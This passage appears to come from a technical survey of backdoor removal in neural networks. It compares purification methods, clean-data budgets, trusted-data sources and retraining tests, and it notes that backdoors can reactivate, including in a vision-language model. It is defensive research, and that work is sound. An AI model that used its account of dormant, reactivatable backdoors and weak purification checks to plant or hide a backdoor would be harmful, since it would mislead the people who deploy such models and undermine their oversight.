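| I-BAU | 2.93 | 2.51 | fail | pass |
| FE-tuning (feature extractor only) | 3.18 | 2.96 | fail | pass |
| NGF | 6.69 | 3.61 | fail | fail |
| FT-init | 16.72 | 1.15 | fail | fail |
| FT+SAM | 23.72 | 2.58 | fail | fail |

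Only FST passes the stricter rule. Four methods, including I-BAU, pass if the defender tolerates one more point of lost accuracy, so whether 1,000 images are enough for I-BAU depends on the rule.

The rule can also change the smallest budget a study reports. Ten clean images are enough for NFT against WaNet if a researcher accepts any ASR below 10% and ignores accuracy. Under the stricter rule in the table, even 500 images are too few, because NFT still lost 2.64 points of accuracy.

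Accuracy loss also depends on which network it is measured against. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested the label-consistent attack at a 10% rate, at which it alters every image of the target class. The backdoored network had an accuracy of 85.80%, against 95.07% for a network trained on clean data. ANP reduced the ASR to zero and left an accuracy of 84.72%. That is about one point below the backdoored network, within the two-point limit, but more than ten points below the clean one.

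Researchers know the real trigger because they planted the backdoor, and some use it to choose settings as well as to measure the result. In both the FST work and the 2024 study, researchers tried a range of pruning thresholds for ANP and reported a result that combined low ASR with good accuracy. A defender who cannot measure the ASR has to choose the threshold without it and may do worse with the same images. Abad and colleagues list biased selection of settings among the main weaknesses in how researchers evaluate backdoor defences.

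### Backdoors that return after purification

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still have most of what it learned about the backdoor. To test this, Min and colleagues purified networks with five methods, then trained them briefly on a small, mostly clean set that included a few poisoned images. A few poisoned images should barely teach a network a new backdoor, so a sharp rise in ASR suggests that much of the old one was still there.

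They ran the same test on a network that had never had a backdoor and on networks that had undergone exact purification. Here the defender knows the trigger, adds it to a tenth of the trusted images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the network on the whole set. No ordinary defender can do this, but it provides a standard for thorough removal.

BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and uses it to retrain the network. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) before and after this retraining for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

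| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
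| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

FST had the lowest average ASR of the five methods before retraining, but retraining restored the backdoor almost completely. Against BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, the attack in the worked example, FST left an ASR of 1.48% and lost only 0.30 points of accuracy. That easily passes the stricter rule, but retraining raised the ASR to 90.07%. After exact purification, retraining raised the ASR only from 0.54% to 0.68%.

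Two exceptions were ANP against Blended at a 1% rate, where ASR was only 0.82% after retraining, and I-BAU against BadNets on ResNet-50, a larger network, where it was 17.94%. The test also depends on the number of poisoned images, because a clean network starts to learn the backdoor too if there are more of them. Even the never-backdoored network reached 8.12% on Blended, so a rise of a few points means little, but most of the rises in the table are far larger.

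The test matters in practice if someone later fine-tunes the purified network on data that an attacker has tampered with. Min and colleagues also developed an attack that slightly alters the triggered images and leaves the purified network's weights unchanged. It raised the ASR by about 66 points on average. They call it query-based, but computing the alterations required a retrained copy of the network, which an attacker limited to queries would not have. Alterations computed for one purification method gave an average ASR of 32.1% on networks purified with other methods.

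*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also concludes that backdoors remain dormant after purification, and reports that small changes to the original trigger can reactivate them.

### Why exact purification lasts

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the network away from its backdoored state. They drew a straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the purified weights W₁ and measured the ASR along it:

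W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, for t from 0 to 1

Networks purified with the ordinary methods tended to regain an ASR above 20% once t fell below 0.5, roughly halfway back to the backdoored weights. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below about 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. The ordinary methods had therefore stopped as soon as the ASR was low, when a little training could still restore the backdoor. This agrees with the distance explanation of why fine-tuning fails, except that here the ASR was already low.

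Errors on clean images hardly changed along the same line, so the defender can learn almost nothing from clean accuracy about how far the network has moved.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), makes the network correct its errors at a point closer to the backdoored weights. It minimises

E[L(f(W + ρ·W_d/‖W_d‖; x), y)], where W_d = W₀ − W

over the trusted images and a set of images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each step, the defender takes the current weights W, moves a distance ρ towards the backdoored weights and computes the gradient there. The defender then applies that gradient to W. Because the backdoor is more active at the intermediate point, the gradient still pushes against it after the ASR at W has become low.

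On the four attacks in the table above, PAM's average ASR was 2.24% before retraining and 4.55% afterwards. Min and colleagues say that the average after retraining was below 4.5% on all three datasets they tested, but their results for Tiny-ImageNet give 7.48%.

More thorough removal reduced accuracy more. Against Blended, a step size ρ of 0.3 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and gave an ASR of 10.06% after retraining. With ρ at 0.5, accuracy fell by 1.43 points and the ASR was 2.69%, and with ρ at 0.9 the figures were 2.78 points and 0.30%. The two smaller step sizes pass the stricter rule, although the ASR after retraining was nearly four times as high at 0.3 as at 0.5. The largest step size fails the rule, although it removed the backdoor most thoroughly.

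Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. They recommend that defenders choose ρ so that accuracy on validation images stays above a threshold, such as 92%. Defenders can check this without the trigger.

### Results against harder triggers

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the retraining test on ten attacks. It gives each method 5% clean data and compares it with "idealised" unlearning, the paper's version of exact purification. The table shows averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SAU is an earlier method that trains on deliberately misleading images.

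| Method | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR after purification (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised unlearning | 2.97 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BI-BAU | 6.14 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| PAM | 7.18 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| ANP | 3.98 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BTI-DBF | 4.41 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 5.90 | 10.83 | 77.73 |

Even with the real trigger, removal lowered accuracy by almost three points on average, which would fail a two-point limit. Removal was also not always permanent. The ASR of Refool, the reflection attack, rose from 2.60% to 70.80% after retraining. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacks such as Refool to an overlap between the backdoor and the ordinary task, so a method that targets the backdoor also disturbs the ordinary task.

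BI-BAU, their own method, alters images so that they keep their original content but shift the network's features in the direction of the backdoor, then trains the network to classify them correctly. Some of its terms protect accuracy and others direct the training against the backdoor. In a test on four attacks, the accuracy terms alone gave 87.08% accuracy but an ASR of 74.62% after retraining. The terms against the backdoor alone gave 80.82% accuracy and an ASR of 6.82%, and using both gave 84.16% and 5.50%.

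PAM did much worse in the newer study than in the one that introduced it. Its ASR against BadNets after retraining was 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in the earlier study. ANP did much better, with an ASR of 3.60% compared with 100% in the earlier study. The starting networks had an accuracy of 90.00% in the newer study and 94.04% in the earlier one, and other settings may have differed too. In both studies, most purified networks regained their backdoors, but the methods that prevented this were different.

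### What this does to the minimum budgets

The small numbers of clean images reported for FST, NFT and other methods were enough to stop a trigger from working, but they may not be enough to remove the backdoor. For example, FST's low attack success rate with 50 images does not show how much of the backdoor would return after further training.

No published study appears to repeat the retraining test with trusted sets of several sizes. The 2024 study varied the attack, the poisoning rate, the dataset and the network, while Zhu and colleagues used a default clean budget of 5%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* comes closest, with a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Models purified by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned samples, and the ASR rose more slowly with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify.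 But the test varied the number of poisoned samples, not clean ones, and included no never-backdoored model to show how much of the rise came from new learning.

More clean images might not make removal more permanent. Exact purification needs no additional images because the defender adds the trigger to images already in the trusted set, so knowing the trigger seems to matter more than having more data. A larger set could still help indirectly, since PAM and BI-BAU both lose accuracy when they push harder against the backdoor, and extra clean images usually limit that loss. A defender with 5,000 images might therefore be able to take a larger step than one with 500 without losing too much accuracy, but this is an untested guess.

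### What a defender can check without the trigger

The simplest check is to measure clean accuracy on images the defender did not use for purification. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption, but a defender with few images has to take it from the same small supply used for purification. If accuracy is about 93%, an estimate from 500 held-out images has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With 50 images the standard error is about 3.6 points, which is too imprecise to enforce a two-point limit. Comparing the network's predictions on the same images before and after purification would help, but a defender with 50 images in total would still have few to compare.

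A defender can also reconstruct a trigger and measure the ASR with it. A low ASR shows that the network does not respond to the reconstructed trigger, which may differ from the real one. Min and colleagues conclude from BTI-DBF's results that current methods do not recover all the features of a backdoor.

Looking inside the network is harder still, because a defender without triggered images would struggle to identify backdoor-related activity. *Breaking the False Sense of Security* introduced the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares this activity in the purified network with that in the original. The coefficient can also disagree with the retraining test. Against BadNets, Zhu and colleagues report rescaled coefficients of 0.17 for SAU and 0.62 for ANP, where 0 means little trace of the backdoor and 1 a strong one. After retraining, however, the ASR was 96.90% for SAU and only 3.60%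 for ANP.

A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, remove it, and take its disappearance as a sign that the original has gone too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested such a defence on a model that retrieves documents for AI search, using 27,500 clean samples. In one version, the planted backdoor worked on 100% of the test pairs after planting and 0% after removal, but the original backdoor persisted. A defender relying on this check would have wrongly concluded that the original was gone, though the defence was designed for image classification and might do better there.

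## Must the clean data come from the same distribution as the training set?

A defender who downloads a network from a stranger often has no access to its training images and must find replacements, such as new photographs of the same things, pictures from another collection, or generated images. The best evidence on replacements comes from Wei and colleagues, who kept the trusted set at 5% of the training set's size and changed only its source. Every replacement they tried removed a BadNets backdoor, but photographs from another collection lowered clean accuracy by up to 12.3 points compared with held-out images from the original dataset.

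Researchers have mostly tested purification with clean images from the same dataset as the training data. According to a list by Wei and colleagues, the work on NAD, ANP and FT-SAM took its trusted images from the training set itself, so the networks had already seen them. The work on I-BAU and fine-pruning used held-out images from the same dataset, and Yang and colleagues likewise used 1% of the test set. The number of images that was enough in those tests may therefore be too small for a defender whose images come from elsewhere.

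### Five sources at one budget

Wei and colleagues trained each backdoored network on 95% of a dataset and kept the other 5% back. They then assembled trusted sets of equal size (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) from five sources:

- **Seen** images are clean ones from the 95% that the network trained on. The researchers picked them out with perfect knowledge of which images were poisoned, so the results are a best case for a defender who has to filter a suspect training set.
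- **Reserved** images are the 5% that they kept back. The network has not seen them, but they come from the same distribution.
- **Brightened** images have altered brightness, a change that the researchers kept out of the original training. They stand for photographs from different lighting conditions.
- **Synthetic** images come from generative models.
- **External** images, available only for CIFAR-10, are ImageNet photographs, selected to suit the CIFAR-10 classes and shrunk to the same size.

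They planted seven backdoors at a 10% poisoning rate: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, low-frequency, input-aware, SSBA and SIG. They tried seven defences. Five tune the network's weights: vanilla fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST, NAD and SAU. The other two change much less of the network. ANP prunes neurons, and NPD inserts a small trainable layer that filters out the trigger's effect without changing the existing weights.

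The table gives clean accuracy and ASR (both in per cent) for six of the defences against BadNets, on a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Reserved | Brightened | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| FST | 86.53 / 0.23 | 86.31 / 0.53 | 85.04 / 0.29 | 77.55 / 0.29 |
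| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |
| ANP | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |
| NPD | 87.85 / 0.20 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 |

The attack success rate was 3.23% or lower in all 24 tests, and the external images did about as well as the reserved ones. Accuracy depended much more on the source of the images. Replacing reserved images with synthetic ones lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, though SAU gained 1.7 points. External images lowered it by 3.5 to 12.3 points.

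BadNets is easy to remove, so these ASRs are favourable. With FT-SAM and photographs from another collection, the ASR was 10.07% for Blended and 3.32% for the low-frequency attack, so this approach removed most of the backdoor even for Blended.

### Why unfamiliar images help and hurt

The network already classifies its own training images with high confidence, so these images barely change its weights. Unfamiliar images cause larger errors and therefore larger updates, which move the weights further from their backdoored starting point. D3 maximises this distance.

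The same corrections also fit the network to the external images. A shrunken ImageNet photograph of a truck may differ from a CIFAR-10 truck in background, framing and sharpness, but the network is still tested on CIFAR-10 images. A trusted set made up entirely of external images does nothing to preserve features that are useful only for CIFAR-10 images.

Unseen images helped most against Blended, where vanilla fine-tuning on seen images had failed. When seen images were already enough to remove a backdoor, Wei and colleagues found that switching to unseen images could either lower the ASR further or raise it.

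The size of the shift does not predict the loss of accuracy well. On a t-SNE map of the backdoored network's features, brightened images lay a moderate distance from the seen ones, while synthetic and external images lay furthest away. But synthetic images preserved accuracy far better than external ones. One guess is that the generators reproduced what distinguishes the CIFAR-10 classes but left traces that matter little for classification.

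In their abstract, Wei and colleagues call a high-quality in-distribution set "essential for effective purification", but in their conclusion they write that in-distribution data preserves the network's usefulness and is less effective at removing backdoors. The two statements are compatible if "effective purification" includes keeping accuracy. In that case, the first describes the accuracy results and the second describes the ASR results.

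The conclusion is still too broad. The failure against Blended came from using images the network had seen in training, whereas every method in the table removed BadNets using reserved images, which are also in-distribution. In-distribution images that the network has never seen have some of the effect of unfamiliar data, and for most methods they reduce accuracy less than any other unseen source.

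### Methods that depend less on the source, and one that depends on it more

ANP and NPD leave most weights unchanged, so unsuitable images can do less damage to the network. When external images replaced reserved ones, NPD lost 3.5 points of accuracy and ANP 6.3, compared with 6.9 to 12.3 for the four tuning methods in the table. Wei and colleagues describe ANP and NPD as only slightly less sensitive, which seems right because ANP's loss was close to SAU's, and with brightened images ANP lost 2.1 points, more than any other method.

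ANP uses the trusted images to estimate which neurons the ordinary task needs. If those images do not represent that task, ANP may remove neurons that matter for the original images. Changing few weights limits this damage but does not prevent it.

OrthoPurify, the method from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, depends on the distribution more directly. It is designed for an attacker who fine-tunes part of a public model on poisoned data. The defender can therefore subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get the attacker's update, ΔW, and purify it in three steps:

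1. The defender fine-tunes the public model on a few clean samples, which gives a second update that approximates what honest training would have done.
2. OrthoPurify compares the main directions of the two updates. Most lie within 30° of each other, but backdoored updates also contain a direction more than 70° away from the clean ones.
3. It removes from ΔW every direction that is more than 50° away.

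OrthoPurify can find the suspicious directions with very little clean data. After two training steps with eight samples each, the directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model. But the argument for stopping so early assumes that the clean samples come from the same distribution as the task data. With samples from another task, clean training would move the weights in other directions too, and OrthoPurify could misidentify useful parts of the update as the backdoor and delete them.

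### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues propose changing the images to suit the network. Their method, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), adjusts each trusted image slightly so that the backdoored network classifies it correctly with more confidence. It solves

min over g of Σᵢ ℓ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), subject to ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ δ

where xᵢ is a trusted image, yᵢ its correct label, f the backdoored network and ℓ the classification loss. The function g makes the adjustment, and δ limits how far it can move an image. The reasoning is that the network is most confident about its own training images, so an image that earns high confidence should resemble them. The defender needs no original images for this, because the network itself provides the guidance.

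In the experiments, g added a separate pattern of pixel changes to each image, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. The researchers optimised each pattern for 100 steps, starting from zero, then ran the usual purification methods on the adjusted images.

With external images and BadNets, GIC raised the accuracy of all six methods in the table above, by 1.7 points for NPD and up to 8.6 points for vanilla fine-tuning, which reached 85.06%. Accuracy was still 1.8 to 3.7 points lower than with unadjusted reserved images. With adjusted synthetic images, accuracy was at most about 1.1 points lower than with unadjusted reserved images, and sometimes higher.

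The next table shows FT-SAM's results against other attacks and on other datasets. Arrows go from unadjusted to adjusted images.

| Dataset and trusted set | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, external | BadNets | 79.66 → 86.99 | 0.80 → 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, external | Blended | 80.45 → 88.71 | 10.07 → 10.47 |
| CIFAR-10, external | Input-aware | 85.13 → 90.54 | 1.58 → 1.36 |
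| CIFAR-10, external | SIG | 80.87 → 85.13 | 0.63 → 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, external | Low-frequency | 82.36 → 89.77 | 3.32 → 3.53 |
| CIFAR-10, external | WaNet | 83.64 → 89.72 | 1.60 → 1.79 |
| GTSRB, synthetic | BadNets | 90.08 → 96.62 | 0.43 → 0.35 |
| GTSRB, synthetic | Blended | 88.41 → 92.02 | 0.76 → 1.35 |
| GTSRB, synthetic | Input-aware | 93.42 → 96.04 | 0.89 → 0.41 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, synthetic | BadNets | 15.39 → 39.62 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
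| Tiny-ImageNet, synthetic | Blended | 18.56 → 43.06 | 0.16 → 0.36 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, synthetic | Input-aware | 22.02 → 45.02 | 1.95 → 1.57 |

The largest gains were on Tiny-ImageNet, where unadjusted synthetic images had left the network with 15.39% accuracy and an ASR of 0.04%. The low ASR means little at that accuracy, because even a network guessing at random among the 200 classes would choose the target class only 0.5% of the time.

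The adjusted images may still help less than a few real ones. With one real image per class (200 in total), NFT kept 48.47% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet after removing most of a Trojan backdoor, whereas FT-SAM kept 39.62% against BadNets with 5,000 adjusted synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, NFT purified a WaNet network with 100 real images and kept 88.02% accuracy. FT-SAM kept 83.64% with 2,500 external images and 89.72% after GIC adjusted them. These comparisons are rough because the methods and starting networks differ, but they suggest that a defender should collect a few real images before gathering thousands from elsewhere.

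GIC also loses some of the advantage of unfamiliar data, because adjusted images cause smaller errors and so change the weights less. In the BadNets tests, adjustment raised the ASR in 15 of 24 combinations of method and source, by less than one point each time. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the gain in accuracy.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Wei and colleagues support GIC with a theorem about a simplified two-class network. Let φ(x) be the features of image x, W the weights of the final layer, and M the length of the longest feature vector the network can produce. Take a training image x′ that the network classifies with the same confidence p as the adjusted image g(x). Then

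‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) · (log((1 − p)/p))²

The theorem holds because the two feature vectors, having equal confidence, extend equally far in the direction of W but can differ in every other direction, as far as the maximum length M allows.

Suppose M is 10, the length of W is 1 and the confidence is 99%. The logarithm is about −4.60 and its square is 21.1, so the squared distance is at most 400 − 84.5 = 315.5, and the distance is at most 17.8. Two vectors of length 10 or less are at most 20 apart, so the theorem rules out only the top 11% of possible distances. Two images with 99% confidence could still have very different features.

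The bound becomes tight only when p approaches the highest confidence the network can output. In this example, p would have to reach about 99.995% to bring the limit down to 2. If M were 5, a confidence of 99% would give a limit of 3.9 out of a possible 10. The theorem doesn't guarantee that adjusted images come close to the maximum confidence.

High confidence is also weak evidence of resemblance, because work on adversarial examples has shown that pixel changes well below 0.1 can make an ordinary network give a chosen answer with near certainty. The gains in accuracy are better support for GIC, as is a t-SNE map on which the features of external images lay close to those of seen images after adjustment.

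### Could calibration recreate the trigger?

GIC looks for pixel changes that would make a backdoored network more confident, and the trigger is one such change. This is unlikely to cause trouble for images outside the target class, because the trigger would push their predictions towards the wrong class and raise the loss that GIC minimises.

Images of the target class differ because the trigger raises confidence in their correct label. About 250 of the 2,500 trusted images in the CIFAR-10 experiments belong to this class. If GIC added a trigger-like pattern to them, the defender would be fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carry the pattern, much as a clean-label attacker would want.

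The theorem does not protect against this, since x′ can be any training image with the same confidence, including a poisoned one. At a 10% poisoning rate, an attack that relabels its images adds about as many poisoned images to the target class as it originally had. An image that resembles a training image of that class could therefore resemble a triggered one.

Wei and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that the limit δ keeps each adjusted image close to the original and stops GIC from adding arbitrary patterns, especially ones resembling triggers that change an image heavily. They also report that they checked the adjusted images and found no characteristics of poisoned data, even for attacks that change images only slightly.

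The 0.1 limit protects well against a white square, which changes some pixels by far more than that, but less well against faint triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Blended trigger with a weight of 0.2 changes a pixel by less than 0.1 wherever the two pictures differ by less than half the range. Still, with FT-SAM and external images, adjustment raised the ASR by only 0.40 points for Blended and 0.70 for SIG, so there is no sign that GIC planted a new backdoor or strengthened the old one by much. However, FT-SAM is a strong method and might have removed a pattern that vanilla fine-tuning would have kept.

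A defender could avoid most of the risk by not adjusting images of the suspected target class. Yang and colleagues identified that class correctly in every test, using a small batch of clean images. Whether the two methods work well together is an open question.

### Overlap with the training data in malware classifiers

Results outside image classification are less favourable to unseen data. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) purifies networks that label software as malicious or benign. The attacker wants malware with a trigger to pass as benign. The attack can hide any malware in EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, but only the Kuguo family in AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps.

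PBP, their method, uses the trusted set twice:

1. The defender trains a new network from scratch on the trusted set. It has to classify the samples correctly and also match the average and variance of activations that each layer of the backdoored network recorded during its own training. Those records include the influence of poisoned samples.
2. The defender marks the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients in this training as likely carriers of the backdoor.
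3. The defender adds random noise to the weights of the original, backdoored network.
4. The defender fine-tunes that network on the trusted set and, in alternate rounds, reverses the direction of the updates to the marked neurons.

Nguyen and colleagues normally set aside 10% of the training data as the trusted set. To test whether purification works with data the network was trained on, they replaced a growing share of the trusted set with such data, keeping the set's size constant. Before purification, the attack success rate was above 99% on both datasets.

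| Share of trusted set that the network had seen | AndroZoo: accuracy / ASR (%) | EMBER: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.86 / 0.89 | 96.41 / 17.58 |
| 20% | 96.79 / 0.03 | 96.32 / 17.42 |
| 40% | 94.98 / 0.03 | 96.14 / 12.86 |
| 60% | 94.55 / 0.03 | 96.44 / 15.20 |
| 80% | 96.42 / 0.03 | 96.44 / 15.84 |
| 100% | 95.92 / 0.03 | 96.47 / 14.47 |

Seen samples worked at least as well as unseen ones and may have lowered the ASR slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original data makes it easier to recreate the relationship between ordinary and backdoor neurons in the first step. PBP also relies less on unfamiliar data to move the weights, because its noise and reversed updates already do so. Vanilla fine-tuning has neither, which would explain why it did worse with seen images in the Blended test.

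ASR on EMBER can't be read in the usual way, because the attacker built the trigger from features typical of benign software, and it fooled even a network without a backdoor 70.19% of the time. With PBP, ASR was 13% to 18%, so the purified network was much less likely than a clean one to treat these features as signs of benign software. This probably contributed to its loss of two to three points of accuracy.

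Weaker methods often failed even with in-distribution data. With the same 10% trusted set, vanilla fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 99.5% on EMBER and 81.5% on AndroZoo. FST also failed on EMBER. On AndroZoo, at a 5% poisoning rate, FST left an ASR of 1.90% with 10% clean data, but 95.72% with 5% and 100% with 1% or 2%. It needed nearly 10,000 apps to suppress triggers there, compared with only 50 images on CIFAR-10, so the amount of clean data that suffices for image classification can be a poor guide to other fields, even when the trusted data matches the training data.

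### Class balance and variety

A trusted set can come from the same source as the training data but have a different mix of classes. Nguyen and colleagues varied the ratio of malicious to benign samples in the trusted set, again keeping its total size constant. The training data had about one malicious app for every eleven benign ones in AndroZoo, and equal numbers of malicious and benign samples in EMBER.

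| AndroZoo: malicious per benign | Accuracy / ASR (%) | EMBER: malicious per benign | Accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.12 / 49.15 | 0.10 | 83.21 / 35.02 |
| 0.04 | 96.92 / 0.14 | 0.20 | 94.02 / 21.31 |
| 0.08 | 96.86 / 0.89 | 0.40 | 95.81 / 25.92 |
| 0.10 | 96.90 / 0.27 | 0.60 | 95.87 / 29.03 |
| 0.12 | 97.53 / 0.00 | 0.80 | 96.93 / 20.79 |
| 0.15 | 97.26 / 0.07 | 1.00 | 96.41 / 17.58 |

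On AndroZoo, PBP tolerated half the original proportion of malware but failed at about a tenth, when the trusted set contained roughly 100 malicious apps. With about 380, it removed the backdoor. On EMBER, at a ratio of 0.10, the trusted set still contained more than 5,000 malicious programs, yet accuracy fell to 83.21% and the ASR was twice as high as with a balanced set. The number of malicious samples therefore cannot explain the failures by itself. Matching the original balance also seems to matter, as Nguyen and colleagues conclude, although the attacks on the two datasets differed too.

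Accuracy understates the damage on AndroZoo because about 90% of the apps are benign, so a network that called everything benign would score about 90%. With a 1% trusted set and a 0.5% poisoning rate, PBP left an ASR of 2.90%, but accuracy fell from 98.53% to 91.29%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such losses to the purified network labeling benign apps as malware.

Variety within a class also mattered. The AndroZoo training set contained 323 malware families. When the trusted set covered only three of them, the ASR was 100% after purification and accuracy fell to 91.95%. With about 30 families, the ASR was 0.62% and accuracy was 96.27%. The defender evidently does not need every family, and in PBP's tests a single sample could represent a rare one. For image datasets, the equivalent risk would be a trusted set with enough pictures of dogs, but all of one breed.

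Trusted data that resembles the training set can also make a backdoor harder to remove. Malware families share code and libraries, and some benign apps contain features that overlap with the attacker's trigger. Nguyen and colleagues think that these apps, correctly labelled benign, can keep the trigger's features linked to the "benign" label during fine-tuning. They give this as the reason results on AndroZoo varied so much between random draws of the trusted set, but they did not test it by removing the overlapping apps. If they are right, a trusted set can help a backdoor survive even if nobody has tampered with it.

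## Can unlabelled data, synthetic data or no data at all do the job?

Researchers have removed common backdoors from CIFAR-10 networks using unlabelled images, synthetic images, or no data at all. They reported losing between 0.7 and two points of accuracy, about the same as with several hundred labelled images. The results are less reliable when the replacement images look different from the training data, the trigger covers the whole image, or the dataset has more classes.

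### Images without labels

Labels are the easiest part to replace, because a backdoored network classifies most clean images correctly and can label them itself. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea through knowledge distillation. As in NAD, a student network learns from a teacher, but here the teacher is the backdoored network and the student copies its outputs.

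1. The defender copies the backdoored network to make the student.
2. In each layer, the defender replaces a random share of the student's weights with new random values. In a ResNet-18, the share is 1% in the early layers and rises to 27% in the last two blocks. The final classification layer gets 10%.
3. The defender gives each unlabelled image to both networks and converts each network's logits z into probabilities, p[k] = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j/T). The temperature T controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes.
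4. The student trains for 100 passes to minimise Σ_k p_t[k]·log(p_t[k]/p_s[k]), where p_t are the teacher's probabilities and p_s the student's. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree.

The second step removes the backdoor. An exact copy would already give the same answers as the teacher on every image, so training would have almost nothing to correct. Random weights break part of the link between trigger and target class, but also damage the ordinary task. Training on the teacher's answers to clean images then repairs the ordinary task. Those answers contain almost no information about the trigger, so the student is unlikely to relearn it.

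Pang and colleagues randomise a larger share of the deep layers because, on a t-SNE map, randomising only the early layers destroyed the clusters of clean images without breaking the backdoor. Randomising the same share of every layer worked almost as well, with an average attack success rate of 3.87% and accuracy of 91.39%, against 3.74% and 91.59% with shares that rise with depth. Only the reverse pattern, with most of the randomising in the early layers, lowered accuracy substantially, to 86.30%.

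They tested six attacks (BadNets, Blended, input-aware, label-consistent, SIG and WaNet) and trained 14 networks for each, so their averages are steadier than most in this field. They took the trusted images from the part of the test set that they did not use for evaluation. The table gives average ASR and clean accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Images | CIFAR-10: ASR / accuracy | GTSRB: ASR / accuracy |
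|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 97.18 / 92.74 | 97.48 / 97.91 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 2,500 labelled | 21.31 / 91.98 | 54.87 / 99.81 |
| NAD | 2,500 labelled | 11.26 / 91.82 | 31.83 / 99.83 |
| I-BAU | 2,500 labelled | 10.47 / 91.19 | 5.27 / 99.75 |
| ANP | 2,500 labelled | 1.56 / 90.14 | 16.29 / 95.84 |
| Distillation | 2,500 unlabelled | 3.74 / 91.59 | 0.54 / 97.05 |
| Distillation | 5,000 unlabelled | 4.87 / 92.11 | 1.26 / 98.16 |

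Against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 97.14%, while distillation left 1.81%. Labels still helped on GTSRB, where three of the four labelled methods raised accuracy by almost two points. The distilled student's accuracy stayed close to that of its teacher, whose mistakes it had learned to copy.

Doubling the number of unlabelled images improved accuracy but raised the average ASR on both datasets. Most of the rise came from one attack per dataset. WaNet's ASR rose from 9.86% to 16.67% on CIFAR-10, and SIG's from 1.59% to 6.31% on GTSRB. ASR may have risen because the student made the same number of passes over the data, and so spent twice as many updates imitating a backdoored teacher.

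### When the teacher passes its backdoor on

The student is safe only if the images do not activate the backdoor. Pang and colleagues tested this by purifying CIFAR-10 networks with images from other datasets: traffic signs from GTSRB, 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, and a more varied set of 20,000 ImageNet images covering 1,000 classes, which they call Tiny-ImageNet++. The first six rows give the ASR after purification, in per cent.

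| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Blended | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| Input-aware | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Label-consistent | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| SIG | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
| WaNet | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
| Average accuracy | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

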